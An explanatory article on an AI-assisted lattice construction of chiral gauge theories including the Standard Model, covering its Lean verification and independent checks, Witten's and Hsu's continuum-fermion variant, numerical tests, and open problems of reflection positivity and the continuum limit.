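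The formal proof covers a supplement called the *Mathematical companion*, which contains the mathematical statements of the SU(5) construction and its restriction to the four possible Standard Model groups. All sixteen modules of the Lean code compiled without errors or warnings. Compiling alone would not be enough, because Lean users can add axioms and could declare the desired theorem to be one. A separate check therefore traced the axioms behind the proofs and found only Lean's standard ones, with no placeholders for missing proofs. Lean's kernel then rechecked the finished proofs.

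Craig extends the method to other SU($N$) theories, but he does not mention them in his description of the Lean code. The evidence for this extension seems to be the written argument in the paper.

A formal proof settles whether a conclusion follows from given definitions and assumptions, but not whether these are the right ones. The overlap operator provides an example. Its definition starts from $H=\gamma_5(aD_W-1)$. Suppose someone typed a plus sign by mistake:

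$$H=\gamma_5(aD_W+1).$$

Without gauge fields, a momentum with $k$ components equal to $\pi/a$ then gives $H=(2k+1)\gamma_5$. The sign of $H$ is $\gamma_5$ for all sixteen species, so $aD=2$ for each, including the fermion that was meant to be light. The Ginsparg–Wilson relation would still hold, because its proof uses only $(\operatorname{sign}H)^2=1$. Lean would accept that proof, but the theory would contain no light fermions.

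The order of the words in a theorem can matter just as much. Compare two statements:

1. There is a plaquette bound $\varepsilon>0$ such that a suitable measure exists for every lattice size $L$.
2. For every lattice size $L$, there is a plaquette bound $\varepsilon>0$ such that a suitable measure exists.

Craig's theorem is of the first kind. The second statement is weaker because it allows the bound to shrink as the lattice grows, for example as $\varepsilon=1/L^2$. In U(1), the flux through a plane satisfies $|m|<\varepsilon L^2/2\pi$. With $\varepsilon=1/L^2$, this limit would be less than one on every lattice, so the theorem would exclude all fields with magnetic flux. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement.

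The assumptions also need checking, because a valid proof can leave one of the hardest parts of the problem unproved. For example, someone could prove that a measure exists by assuming that the sum over refinements converges. Craig writes that the Lean checks apply to the formal statements "under their recorded assumptions". AI agents reviewed whether these statements and assumptions match the mathematical companion. A verification supplement contains their review, the source code and the software versions, so others can repeat the comparison.

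SiliconANGLE (2026) made a similar point about Astra's earlier results in mathematics. Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. For the lattice measure, a physicist can check Theorem 4.1 against Lüscher's list of conditions, which is much older than Craig's proof.

Even a perfect match would not settle every question about the physics, where Craig says "there is a great deal more that can go wrong". For example, a measure could satisfy all of Lüscher's conditions and still belong to a theory with negative probabilities.

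### A chiral theory in two dimensions

The second check is a similar construction in two spacetime dimensions, which Craig presents in a supplement, *A two-dimensional chiral SU(5) measure*. In two dimensions, the gauge anomaly is proportional to a product of two charges instead of three, and left- and right-moving fermions contribute to it with opposite signs.

A chiral SU(5) theory in two dimensions therefore needs different fermions. For instance, three right-moving 5s could balance a left-moving 10. If the five colors have charges $1,-1,0,0,0$, the squares of the charges add up to 6 for the 10 and 2 for each 5, so three 5s match the 10.

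Two dimensions make direct calculations much easier. An $8\times8$ lattice has 64 sites, so with two spinor components and the example's 25 color components, a fermion field has 3,200 components. An ordinary computer can then find all the eigenvectors of $H$. On a four-dimensional lattice of the same width, storing the matrix $\operatorname{sign}H$ in full would take almost a terabyte. A refinement also multiplies the number of sites by only 9, instead of 81 in four dimensions.

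In selected examples, the supplement compares directly calculated currents with the theory's response to gauge transformations and with the phases of the full determinants. The two-state example shows what such a comparison involves. At $\theta=60^\circ$, the measure term is $-\frac14$ per radian, so the current predicts a phase of exactly $-90^\circ$ for a full turn of $\beta$. One can also divide the turn into $n$ equal steps and project the state onto the next allowed direction at each step. The phase of the result is that of

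$$\left(\tfrac34+\tfrac14e^{-2\pi i/n}\right)^n.$$

| Steps | Phase from repeated projection |
|---|---|
| 4 | $-73.7^\circ$ |
| 12 | $-88.4^\circ$ |
| 100 | $-89.98^\circ$ |

The two calculations share little except the definition of the allowed state, so a sign error or a missing factor of two in the current would show up immediately. On a lattice, one instead multiplies the large matrices $\hat P_-$ and takes a determinant. The paper gives no figures for the SU(5) comparisons.

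The two-dimensional theory also has an explicit set of admissible fields, whereas the four-dimensional theorem guarantees only that some positive plaquette bound exists. But the two-dimensional theory is a weaker test of the argument about global anomalies. In four dimensions, spacetime and the loop together have five dimensions, and Craig can choose at most three fixed color vectors in general. In two dimensions, the total is only three, and the same counting allows a fourth vector because its four real components outnumber the three dimensions. Once four colors are fixed, the determinant-one condition leaves nothing to rotate, and the auxiliary connection becomes trivial. The pairing of triplets with antitriplets, needed in four dimensions, has no role in the two-dimensional theory.

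### A second route to the measure

Craig calls a second derivation of the same result "perhaps the most convincing check". The main proof finds the measure term first and builds the measure last. The second derivation roughly reverses this order. It builds the measure directly from a simple reference state, using auxiliary local choices, and averages the phase corrections from these choices.

The two measures agree up to what physicists call local counterterms. This means that their phases may differ by a factor

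$$e^{iC(U)},\qquad C(U)=\sum_x c(x;U),$$

where $c(x;U)$ is gauge-invariant and depends exponentially weakly on links far from $x$. One would not expect closer agreement, because Lüscher's conditions allow this freedom. Adding $C$ to the phase changes the measure term from $\mathfrak L_\eta$ to $\mathfrak L_\eta-\delta_\eta C$. Around a closed loop, $C$ returns to its starting value, so $W$ stays the same and still equals $\mathcal T$. The divergence equation also still holds, since a change of axes does not affect $C$. If $C$ is smooth and has the right lattice symmetries, the new current meets all the conditions that the old one did.

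Equivalently, one can keep the original measure and add $-iC(U)$ to the gauge field's action. Lattice theorists are used to this kind of freedom, because different local lattice actions usually lead to the same continuum theory once one adjusts their couplings.

This check would catch an error in only one of the derivations, such as a wrong estimate in the sum over refinements, but not a mistake in the setting they share, which includes the overlap operator and Lüscher's conditions. Craig describes the second derivation in a single paragraph and does not name a supplement for it, though he does for the other two checks.

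### The outside experts

Apart from Lean's kernel, the checks relied heavily on AI. Craig and his colleagues proposed the tests, but Astra carried them out, and AI agents compared the formal statements with the companion. The review by people who know the field is therefore important, especially for judging whether the theorem describes the right theory.

Craig thanks Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, who have both worked on lattice chiral fermions since the 1990s, for "probing questions throughout the entire arc of this project". Andreas Kronfeld, another lattice theorist, gave advice and commented on the manuscript. According to Newsroom America, all three reviewed Astra's proof, and their questions helped build confidence in the result. Craig does not report what the questions were or whether any exposed an error. But the experts took part in the rounds of revision that led to the final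 proof, so they could influence the argument itself.

Craig rewrote much of Astra's proof himself and discussed it with specialists before he posted it. OpenAI handled some later results differently. On 26 October it announced three discoveries, including the existence of quantum chromodynamics as a continuum theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups that would work out what the results mean.

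Craig still calls the lattice theory a candidate. Newsroom America reports that, in his post, he argues that experts need to discuss the prescription before anyone can decide whether it has all the desired properties. In *GPT-6 Astra y la definición candidata del modelo estándar*, Blanco (2026) likewise objects to a headline that credited Astra with helping physicists "define" the Standard Model. Both articles date from mid-November, and neither mentions a correction to the paper of 6 October. Experts had begun their discussion by then, and Witten's version of the construction was the most prominent contribution.

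## Witten's and Hsu's version with continuum fermions, and other approaches

Craig uses overlap fermions, which are defined on lattice sites, and most of his proof deals with the phase of their measure. In November 2026 Witten described a variant that keeps the gauge field on the lattice but puts the fermions in continuous spacetime. He begins his note by crediting Craig, who "overcame the difficulties" and found a lattice version of chiral gauge theories general enough to include the Standard Model. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, independently proposed the same variant in a paper that appeared while Witten was writing his.

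### Continuum fermions in a lattice gauge field

The variant relies on two facts. Any admissible lattice gauge field extends to a gauge field on continuous spacetime, as in Craig's reconstruction. And the path integral of anomaly-free fermions is well defined in every continuum gauge field. One can therefore start from the links, extend them to a continuum field and integrate over continuum fermions in that field. This gives a complex number, the fermion weight, for every set of links. The remaining integral runs over finitely many links, as in any lattice gauge theory:

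$$Z=\int\prod dU\;e^{-S[U]}\;|\det D_W^+|\;e^{-i\pi\eta(D_Y)}.$$

The last two factors are the magnitude and the phase of the fermion weight.

Witten admits that the second fact may sound like a tautology, since physicists call a theory anomalous when its fermion integral is not well defined. The fact is useful because the integral has an explicit formula, and deriving that formula also shows which anomalies are possible.

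Several physicists had proposed something similar long before. Witten credits Flume and Wyler (1982), Göckeler and Schierholz (1993), and 1995 papers by 't Hooft, Hsu, Kronfeld, Montvay, and Hernández and Sundrum. Kronfeld, who later advised Craig, kept only a finite number of fermion modes and needed extra terms in the action to restore gauge invariance. Witten thinks his own note may mainly add a more precise account of the fermion integral and its anomalies.

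### The eta-invariant

The operator $D_W^+$ is the Dirac operator on four-dimensional spacetime $W$, restricted to fermions of one handedness. It turns them into fields of the other handedness. Its determinant therefore depends on the choice of bases for two different spaces, which makes its phase ambiguous, as for overlap fermions. The magnitude is unambiguous because it is the square root of the determinant of $D_W^{+\dagger}D_W^+$, which maps one space to itself and has no negative eigenvalues. The product of infinitely many eigenvalues still diverges, but standard methods can regulate it without breaking gauge invariance.

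For the phase, Witten treats $W$ as the boundary of a five-dimensional space $Y$. If $W$ is a four-dimensional torus, for example, one can form $Y$ by filling in one of the torus's four circles with a disk. Witten extends the gauge field into $Y$ in any smooth way and places a massive fermion there. This fermion has both kinds of handedness at the boundary, so its theory has no anomaly. But with a suitable boundary condition and a negative mass $m$, it has a massless mode of a single handedness that falls off as $e^{-|m|d}$ at distance $d$ from the boundary. At long distances, only these chiral fermions and a phase from the interior remain.

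That phase comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the five-dimensional Dirac operator $D_Y$. For a fermion of mass $-M$, regulated by a fictitious particle of mass $M$, each eigenvalue contributes the factor

$$\frac{-i\lambda-M}{-i\lambda+M}.$$

If $|\lambda|$ is much smaller than $M$, this is close to $-1$. If one lowers the fermion's mass gradually from $M$ to $-M$, the phase moves to $-\pi$ for a positive eigenvalue and to $+\pi$ for a negative one. Eigenvalues far above $M$ contribute almost nothing. The total phase is therefore $-\pi$ times the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones, with a smooth cutoff for the large ones. This difference is the eta-invariant,

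$$\eta=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\sum_k e^{-\epsilon|\lambda_k|}\operatorname{sign}\lambda_k,$$

where a zero eigenvalue counts as $+1$.

A fermion on a circle shows how it behaves. With a constant gauge potential $a$ between 0 and 1, the Dirac operator has eigenvalues $k+a$ for all whole numbers $k$. The sum gives

$$\eta=1-2a.$$

Each eigenvalue contributes $+1$ or $-1$, but $\eta=\frac12$ for $a=\frac14$. As $a$ approaches 1, $\eta$ approaches $-1$. It then jumps to $+1$ because an eigenvalue changes from negative to nonnegative. The jump of 2 does not affect $e^{-i\pi\eta}=-e^{2\pi ia}$, which varies smoothly.

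### Why the fifth dimension drops out

Nature provides no preferred choice of $Y$, so the formula makes sense only if every choice gives the same phase. Suppose $Y$ and $Y'$ are two choices with the same boundary. Reverse the orientation of $Y'$ and glue the two together, and the result is a closed space $\bar Y$. A theorem by Dai and Freed then implies

$$\frac{e^{-i\pi\eta(Y)}}{e^{-i\pi\eta(Y')}}=e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)}.$$

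The phase is independent of the choice of extension if and only if $e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)}=1$ for every closed five-dimensional space $\bar Y$ and every gauge field on it. The condition is necessary because, if some $\bar Y$ violated it, one could cut out a small ball. The ball and the rest of $\bar Y$ would then be two extensions of the same field on the sphere between them, with different phases.

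On the circle, a fermion of charge $q$ contributes $-e^{2\pi iqa}$, so $n$ fermions together give

$$(-1)^n\,e^{2\pi ia\sum q}.$$

With charges 1, 1 and $-2$, the dependence on the potential $a$ cancels, but a factor of $-1$ remains. Adding a neutral fermion removes this sign. The dependence on $a$ is analogous to a local anomaly, and the remaining sign is analogous to a global one.

The argument in five dimensions also has two parts. A small change in the gauge field changes $\eta$ by a local expression whose coefficient is the cubic anomaly. If the anomalies cancel, which on curved spacetimes also requires the U(1) charges to add up to zero, deforming the gauge field does not change $e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)}$.

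Now suppose $\bar Y$ is itself the boundary of a six-dimensional space $Z$ to which the gauge field extends. The index theorem of Atiyah, Patodi and Singer states that

$$\mathcal I=\int_Z\Phi-\frac{\eta(\bar Y)}2,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is a whole number and $\Phi$ is a polynomial in the field strength and the curvature of spacetime. For anomaly-free fermions $\Phi$ vanishes, so $\eta(\bar Y)$ is an even number and the phase is one.

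The only remaining case to check is a $\bar Y$ that is not such a boundary. For SU(5), no such $\bar Y$ exists. For SU(2), there is essentially one, the product of a circle and a four-dimensional sphere with a single instanton. In this field a doublet has one zero mode and all other eigenvalues come in pairs $\pm\lambda$, so the phase is $-1$. This is the anomaly that Witten found in 1982.

Craig's treatment of closed loops fits this picture because spacetime times the loop is a closed five-dimensional space. Craig computed the phase on that space without the general theorems, so Witten describes part of the construction as new proofs, from first principles, of facts behind the continuum formula.

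The formula also remains smooth where the determinant vanishes. Similarly, when a real number $x$ passes through zero, its absolute value has a corner and its sign jumps, but their product is $x$, which is smooth.

### Instanton sectors

A gauge field with nonzero instanton number cannot extend to any $Y$ whose only boundary is $W$, because the total instanton number on the boundary of a five-dimensional space is always zero. The fermion integral also vanishes in such a field, because the fermions' zero modes do not appear in the action and the integral over a Grassmann variable is zero unless the integrand contains that variable.

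Witten solves the first problem with a second boundary. For example, $Y$ can be spacetime times an interval, with the actual gauge field at one end and a fixed reference field of the same instanton number at the other. He solves the second problem by computing correlation functions with enough fermion fields to absorb the zero modes. For one instanton of the weak force, Hsu counts three quark fields and one lepton field per generation, or twelve for all three generations. The corresponding process changes baryon number and lepton number by three each.

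The boundary condition for $D_Y$ selects modes by the sign of their eigenvalues on the boundary, so it does not cover zero modes. Witten therefore uses a unitary matrix to pair the zero modes of opposite chirality on the two ends. The choice of matrix does not affect the result, because changing it multiplies $e^{-i\pi\eta}$ by a phase that the zero-mode wavefunctions in the formula cancel.

The phases at the reference fields set the theta angles. Craig uses cluster decomposition to restrict such phases. For some gauge groups, such as SU($N$)/$\mathbb Z_N$, the instanton number on a torus can be a fraction. Witten points out that Craig's argument does not apply to the fractional part, because one cannot confine that part to a small region.

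### Evaluating the formula without doublers

A computer cannot store a continuum fermion field, so at some point one must put the fermions on a grid after all. Witten shows that this need not bring the doublers back. The magnitude requires only the operator $D_W^{+\dagger}D_W^+$, which contains second derivatives. In one dimension, the natural lattice version acts on a wave of momentum $p$ as

$$2\psi(x)-\psi(x+1)-\psi(x-1)\;\to\;2-2\cos p.$$

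This vanishes only at $p=0$. At $p=\pi$, where $\sin p$ vanishes and the doubler would appear, it equals 4. One has to discretize the second-order operator directly, because squaring the naive lattice derivative would give $\sin^2p$ and bring back the doubler.

Computing the eta-invariant requires the signs of the eigenvalues of the first-order operator $D_Y$. Witten first computes the eigenvectors $\psi$ of $D_Y^2$. If only one eigenvector has the eigenvalue $\lambda^2$, it is also an eigenvector of $D_Y$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, and this eigenvalue has the same sign as $(\psi,D_Y\psi)$. If several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, one diagonalizes $D_Y$ in the space they span. A computer can thus evaluate the whole formula in principle, but Monte Carlo methods fail because the fermion weight is not positive.

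The boundary condition in this calculation is awkward for a lattice because it depends on the modes of the entire boundary. The five-dimensional theory behind the formula has a local condition, but with that condition the first-order operator can have no eigenvectors. Yonekura (2026), in *Second-order formulation of chiral fermions with a local boundary condition*, gives a simple example on an interval, where the operator becomes $i\,d/d\tau$ and the field must vanish at one end. Its eigenvectors would have to be exponentials, which never vanish, so it has none.

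Yonekura rewrites the theory with second-order operators, which have a complete set of eigenvectors. Their natural lattice version already contains Wilson's mass term, so it has no doublers. He expects its phase to approach $e^{-i\pi\eta}$ in the continuum limit but has not proved this.

### Numerical tests

Two sets of calculations have tested the formula. *Numerical tests of chiral fermion weights with η-invariant phases* (Misumi, 2026) used the 3450 model, a two-dimensional U(1) theory named after the charges of its fermions, which are 3 and 4 for the left-handed ones and 5 and 0 for the right-handed ones. The anomaly cancels because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. The model is a good test because its exact fermion determinant on a torus is known.

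For the case without magnetic flux, Misumi extended the gauge field from lattice links and averaged the phase a charge acquires going around the torus. The averages agreed with the exact values to within 0.04%. When he left out the eta-invariant, the averages fell to about 3% of the exact values. With one unit of flux, the charged fermions have $3+4+5=12$ zero modes. For three smooth gauge fields, the magnitude of a correlation function with twelve fermion fields agreed to within 0.8%.

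Misumi also changed how the gauge field extends into the third dimension. Each charged fermion's phase shifted by 17 to 48 milliradians, but the combined phase shifted by less than 0.02 milliradians. Only the anomaly-free combination showed the independence from the extension that Witten's argument requires.

In four dimensions, there is usually no exact answer to compare with. *Numerical tests of 5D APS η-invariant phases for 4D chiral fermions* (Misumi, 2026) therefore tests the 10 plus 5-bar with gauge fields that do not depend on one of the coordinates, so that the phase also follows from a separate three-dimensional calculation. The main example is an abelian field inside SU(5), for which the fifteen components have charges 2, $-3$, $-1$ and 4.

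| Contribution | Phase in radians |
|---|---|
| One component of charge $-3$ | $-0.14838$ |
| The component of charge 4 | $0.35411$ |
| All fifteen components | $0.00148$ |

Two different five-dimensional extensions reproduced the small total to within 0.03%. In a related test, doubling the gauge field multiplied the phase by 33.4, close to $2^5=32$. This agrees with the rule behind Craig's convergence proof, that the phase begins with products of five color matrices. For a nonabelian SU(4) field, the agreement was within 0.5%. The four-dimensional gauge fields were all smooth functions chosen in advance, so the calculations test the eta-invariant formula but not the extension from lattice links.

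### What Hsu proves

Hsu posted his paper in October 2026 and revised it on 6 November after Witten showed him a draft. He defines the phase by transport from one gauge field to another, as Lüscher and Craig do. For continuum fermions without anomalies, the transport phase around every closed loop is 1, so Hsu needs no measure current. He shows that his phase agrees with Witten's when both use the same reference phases.

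His first theorem states that, at a fixed lattice spacing and volume, the path integral of the Standard Model without Yukawa couplings converges and is exactly gauge-invariant. The proof is short once the fermion weight is known to be continuous. There are finitely many links, each link lies in a compact group, and Hsu limits the size of the Higgs field at every site. A continuous function on such a bounded domain has a finite integral. The theorem does not rule out that the integral is zero, and calculating expectation values requires dividing by it.

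The Yukawa couplings, which Craig's construction omits, take more work because continuum fermions have infinitely many modes. A fermion loop with $n$ Yukawa couplings contains $n$ propagators, each of which falls off as $1/p$ at large momentum. With a cutoff $\Lambda$, the loop therefore grows as

$$\int^\Lambda d^4p\;p^{-n}\sim\Lambda^{4-n},$$

with a logarithm for $n=4$. Odd values of $n$ cancel, because reversing the sign of the Higgs field is a gauge transformation that leaves all links unchanged. Loops with two couplings require corrections to the Higgs field's mass and kinetic terms, and loops with four require a correction to its self-interaction. From six couplings on, the loops converge.

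Hsu puts the cutoff only where the Higgs field couples to fermions, so the fermions still travel as massless continuum particles between these points. He proves that, after the corrections, one can remove the cutoff and still keep the gauge and Higgs fields on the original lattice. He also proves reflection positivity, which guarantees positive probabilities, but only without Yukawa couplings, at zero theta angle, and for a modified extension of the gauge field.

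Hsu calls the technical details in his appendices "entirely AI-led results", produced mostly by GPT Astra and checked by Claude and other models. Witten thanks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for help with many details.

### Comparison with Craig's construction

| | Craig | Witten | Hsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermions | Overlap fermions on the lattice | Continuum fermions | Continuum fermions |
| Theories | Standard Model with any of its four groups, and other theories that meet Craig's conditions | Any compact gauge group with anomaly-free fermions | Standard Model with $q=6$, including the Higgs field and Yukawa couplings |
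| Spacetime | Four-dimensional torus | Any compact space with a spin structure, in any dimension | Four-dimensional torus |
| Locality | Exponential bound on the measure current | No bound on the fermion weight | Left open for distant links |

Witten's version is the most general. It includes the sixteen-dimensional representation of Spin(10), for which Craig's embedding in a larger group fails, but Witten suspects that modest extensions of Craig's and Hsu's arguments would cover the same cases. He considers curved spacetimes because gravity exists, and a consistent theory of matter should make sense on them too.

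Craig's result on locality is stronger than Hsu's. Some dependence on distant links is physical, because a massless fermion can travel any distance and carry the influence of one link to another. Craig's bound on the measure current rules out additional long-range effects from his choice of measure. In the continuum version, the extended gauge field depends only, or almost only, on nearby links, but Hsu has no corresponding bound for the complete fermion weight.

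The two versions could also be different theories. Even if they agreed on all closed loops, they could differ by a gauge-invariant factor $e^{if(U)}$, which leaves every loop phase the same but changes the relative phase of two gauge fields. Liu therefore compared how the two weights respond to small changes in the gauge field, for one SU(5) generation on a torus.

Liu proved that, for smooth fields in which the Dirac operator has no eigenvalues near zero, the weights agree in the continuum limit up to an overall constant and a multiple of the usual gauge-field action, which only shifts the coupling. On a torus of side $L$, the remaining difference in the response is at most proportional to $a/L$. The phases agree most easily because their first contribution comes from a loop with five propagators. The integral of $k^{-5}$ over four-dimensional momenta converges at large $k$, so the short-distance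 details drop out.

Liu's proof doesn't cover Yukawa couplings, gauge fields with instantons, or the rough gauge fields that also enter the path integral. For the cases it covers, it is good evidence that Craig's lattice fermions and Witten's continuum fermions describe the same physics.

### Three other routes

One alternative treats the fifth dimension as real. Kaplan's 1992 work used a finite fifth dimension with two walls that hold fermions of opposite handedness, so the unwanted partners sit on the far wall. A solid such as a ball has only one boundary, so it has no second wall to hold them. Kaplan and Sen's *Weyl Fermions on a Finite Lattice* (2024) tested this idea on a flat, disk-shaped lattice and found edge fermions of a single handedness, which circulate in only one direction. The doubling theorem does not forbid this because the edge states merge with interior states at high energies,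 so their energy curve does not have to return through zero.

These results concern fermions without a fluctuating gauge field. A gauge theory requires extending the boundary's gauge field into the solid, but a field with nonzero instanton number has no smooth extension. Kaplan and Sen argue that their construction describes a theory whose theta angle is zero. This would be interesting in itself, because nobody knows why the strong force has no measurable theta angle.

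Another approach is to start with both left- and right-handed fermions and try to make the unwanted mirror fermions heavy. An ordinary mass term would break gauge invariance, so the mirror fermions must acquire mass through strong interactions among themselves. Wang and Wen's earlier SU(5) proposal uses this approach. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues found numerically that suitable interactions do remove the mirror fermions of the two-dimensional 3450 model.

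Golterman and Shamir, who also questioned Craig about his proof, gave a general argument against this approach in *Constraints on the symmetric mass generation paradigm for lattice chiral gauge theories* (2025). They switch off the gauge field and consider all massless fermions that remain, including composite ones. They argue that if no symmetry breaks spontaneously and there are no massless bosons, the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem applies to these fermions too, so left- and right-handed ones come in equal numbers. A successful mirror model would have to violate one of these assumptions, whereas Craig's construction has no mirror fermions to remove.

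The third route uses exactly solvable models with continuous time and a lattice only in space. A chiral symmetry may act on several neighboring lattice sites at once, but the usual way of coupling it to a gauge field requires it to act on each site separately. Thorngren, Preskill and Fidkowski showed in *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* (2026) that, when the anomalies of certain U(1) symmetries cancel, a short sequence of local operations can make the symmetries act on each site separately. They used this to construct an exactly solvable version of the 3450 model, and argue that a related method works for the hypercharge of the Standard Model in four spacetime dimensions. Seifnashri and colleagues also published exactly solvable chiral models in two dimensions in 2026.

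These models are defined by a Hamiltonian, so their probabilities are automatically positive, whereas Craig still has to show this for his theory. But the models' gauge groups are abelian, so they do not yet include the weak and strong forces.

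## From the lattice definition to continuum theory and computer simulation

At a fixed lattice spacing and volume, Craig's measure makes every expectation value a ratio of two finite integrals, which is well defined unless the denominator is zero. But a particle theory also needs positive probabilities, and physicists would like a continuum limit, in which the lattice spacing goes to zero.

### Positive probabilities

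Hamiltonian models start from quantum states, whereas a path integral in imaginary time gives only averages of fields. Reflection positivity is the condition that lets one recover quantum states from these averages. Treat the time $t=0$ as a mirror. Let $F$ be any expression in the fields at positive times, and let $\Theta F$ be its mirror image at negative times, with complex numbers replaced by their conjugates. The condition is

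$$\langle(\Theta F)\,F\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for every }F.$$

Each $F$ then represents a quantum state, and the average is the state's squared length. Probabilities in quantum theory come from squared lengths, so a negative squared length would mean a negative probability.

It is not enough for the simplest averages to be positive. Suppose the correlation of a field $\phi$ with itself at time separation $t$ is

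$$C(t)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^t-\left(\tfrac14\right)^t,$$

which is positive for every $t>0$. In a consistent theory, each term has the form $p\,e^{-Et}$, where $E$ is the energy of a state that $\phi$ can create and $p\ge0$ is its squared amplitude. Here the second term has $p=-1$. The combination $F=\phi(1)-2\phi(2)$ reveals the problem:

$$\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle=C(2)-4C(3)+4C(4)=\tfrac{12}{64}-\tfrac{28}{64}+\tfrac{15}{64}=-\tfrac1{64}.$$

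For the simplest lattice gauge action, one proves reflection positivity by splitting the action at the mirror into a part at positive times, its mirror image, and terms that join neighboring time steps across the mirror. Craig's theory does not split this way, because the overlap operator couples all time steps to each other and the phase of the measure adds further couplings. That phase comes from infinitely many comparisons between auxiliary lattices, which use a connection reconstructed from links on both sides of the mirror. Exponential locality makes the distant couplings weak, but even a weak coupling can have the wrong sign for reflection positivity.

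The current behaves as an axial vector, which helps with part of the condition. With suitable choices of the free constant phases, reflecting the gauge field reverses the phase of the fermion weight. Each field and its reflection then have complex conjugate weights, so the path integral is real, but positivity is a stronger requirement.

The restriction to admissible fields can cause trouble even without fermions. Consider a U(1) link that can have the angles 0, $\delta$ and $2\delta$. Suppose a change of $\delta$ in one time step is admissible and a change of $2\delta$ is not. If all admissible changes have weight one, the matrix that takes the link from one time step to the next is

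$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues should have the form $e^{-E}$ with real energies $E$, but one is $1-\sqrt2\approx-0.41$. Giving changes of $\delta$ a weight below 0.71 is enough to remove the negative eigenvalue in this example, so a suitable gauge action may solve the problem.

Craig lists the need to "establish reflection positivity compatible with admissibility" as a remaining task. Hsu's partial proof for continuum fermions suggests that the two can be compatible. A violation at nonzero spacing would not necessarily invalidate the definition. Some gauge actions commonly used for QCD violate reflection positivity at distances of a few lattice spacings, and lattice theorists expect it to return in the continuum limit.

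### Several different limits

The construction involves several limits that are easy to confuse.

| Limit | What changes | What stays fixed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Spacing of the auxiliary lattices | Links and physical spacing | Proved |
| Polynomial approximation | Number of terms kept in the current | Lattice | Proved |
| Classical continuum limit | Physical spacing | A smooth gauge field | Proved for the measure current |
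| Quantum continuum limit | Physical spacing and couplings | Physical masses and forces | Open |

For the classical limit, Craig takes a smooth gauge field on a torus of fixed physical size and computes its links at smaller and smaller spacings $a$. In physical units, the measure current is then at most proportional to $a^6$, so each halving of the spacing divides the bound by 64. The power comes from four steps:

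1. Because the anomalies cancel, the current starts at the fourth power of the gauge potential on the links.
2. With suitable color axes near a given link, the potential on each nearby link is proportional to $a^2$. This gives $a^8$.
3. Reversing all four coordinates changes the sign of an axial current in a way that rules out even powers of $a$, so the first possible term is $a^9$.
4. Converting the current to physical units divides it by $a^3$.

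The measure term therefore does not distort the classical theory. But the quantum path integral also includes fields that vary strongly from one site to the next, however small the lattice spacing, and the estimate does not cover them.

Craig also shows that, for a periodic gauge field, the difference between the current on a finite lattice and on an infinite one falls exponentially as the lattice's shortest side grows. This result helps in taking the volume to infinity, but it applies only to the current, not to the averages over all gauge fields.

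### Couplings that shrink and couplings that grow

To take the quantum continuum limit, physicists adjust the couplings as they reduce the spacing so that measurable quantities, such as the proton's mass, stay the same. For the strong force, the coupling $g$ must shrink:

$$\frac1{g^2}\approx\frac{b}{8\pi^2}\ln\frac1{a\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the energy scale at which the force becomes strong. The number $b$ has a positive contribution from gauge bosons that interact with each other and a negative one from fermions. For three generations without a Higgs field, it is as follows, with hypercharge normalized as in SU(5).

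| Group | Gauge bosons | Fermions | $b$ | Coupling at short distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU(3) | 11 | −4 | 7 | Shrinks |
| SU(2) | 22/3 | −4 | 10/3 | Shrinks |
| Hypercharge U(1) | 0 | −4 | −4 | Grows |
| SU(5) | 55/3 | −4 | 43/3 | Shrinks |

A small coupling keeps the plaquettes close to the identity. In SU(3) with the simplest gauge action, the squared magnitudes of the entries of $1-U(p)$ add up to about $2g^2$ on average. As $g$ goes to zero, most plaquettes satisfy any fixed bound even if it is not imposed, so theorists expect admissibility to become irrelevant.

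But the coupling shrinks only logarithmically with the lattice spacing. Typical QCD simulations have $g^2$ near 1, while the known overlap bound of $1/30$ would require $g^2$ below about $1/600$. For QCD without quarks, where $b=11$, the formula then gives a spacing nearly 1,900 powers of ten smaller than a proton. A weaker bound, or an action that suppresses the shortest waves, would allow a much larger spacing.

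The measured hypercharge coupling is about 0.36, or 0.06 per unit of charge when one multiplies the hypercharges by six. With the simplest action, a typical plaquette angle would be about 0.042 radians, more than seven times the bound of $1/180$ that the overlap operator requires for the positron's charge. Because the coupling grows at short distances, a finer lattice would make the angles larger, so one cannot count on the restriction becoming irrelevant by itself.

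The growth of the hypercharge coupling also puts the continuum limit in doubt. In the simplest approximation, the coupling becomes infinite at around $10^{41}$ GeV. Perturbation theory fails before that energy, so this does not prove that the limit doesn't exist, but nobody knows how to take it.

The self-coupling of the Higgs field raises a related problem. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that a one-component scalar field with no other particles has no interactions in the four-dimensional continuum limit. The Standard Model's Higgs field also couples to the top quark, and this coupling lowers the self-coupling at high energies. Calculations suggest that the self-coupling may become negative, which would make the vacuum unstable.

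The Standard Model may thus have no interacting continuum limit of its own. Even so, a lattice with a very small but nonzero spacing could describe everything the model is supposed to describe. Gravity becomes strong near $10^{19}$ GeV, so the model should fail long before the hypercharge coupling becomes infinite. In SU(5), hypercharge is part of a nonabelian group, and the coupling shrinks at high energies. Craig's SU(5) theory, which has no scalar fields, is therefore a more natural candidate for a continuum limit than his lattice Standard Model.

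Craig writes that "a definition of the interacting continuum theory remains open."

### OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists

Twenty days after Craig posted his paper, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in the continuum. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the classical theory in 1954. In its pure form, the theory contains nonabelian gauge fields, such as the gluon field, but no fermions.

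Physicists had used the quantum theory for decades with well-tested approximations and simulations. *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that nobody had proved that the theory without such approximations satisfies a consistent set of axioms. Mathematical physicists had proved this only for simpler theories.

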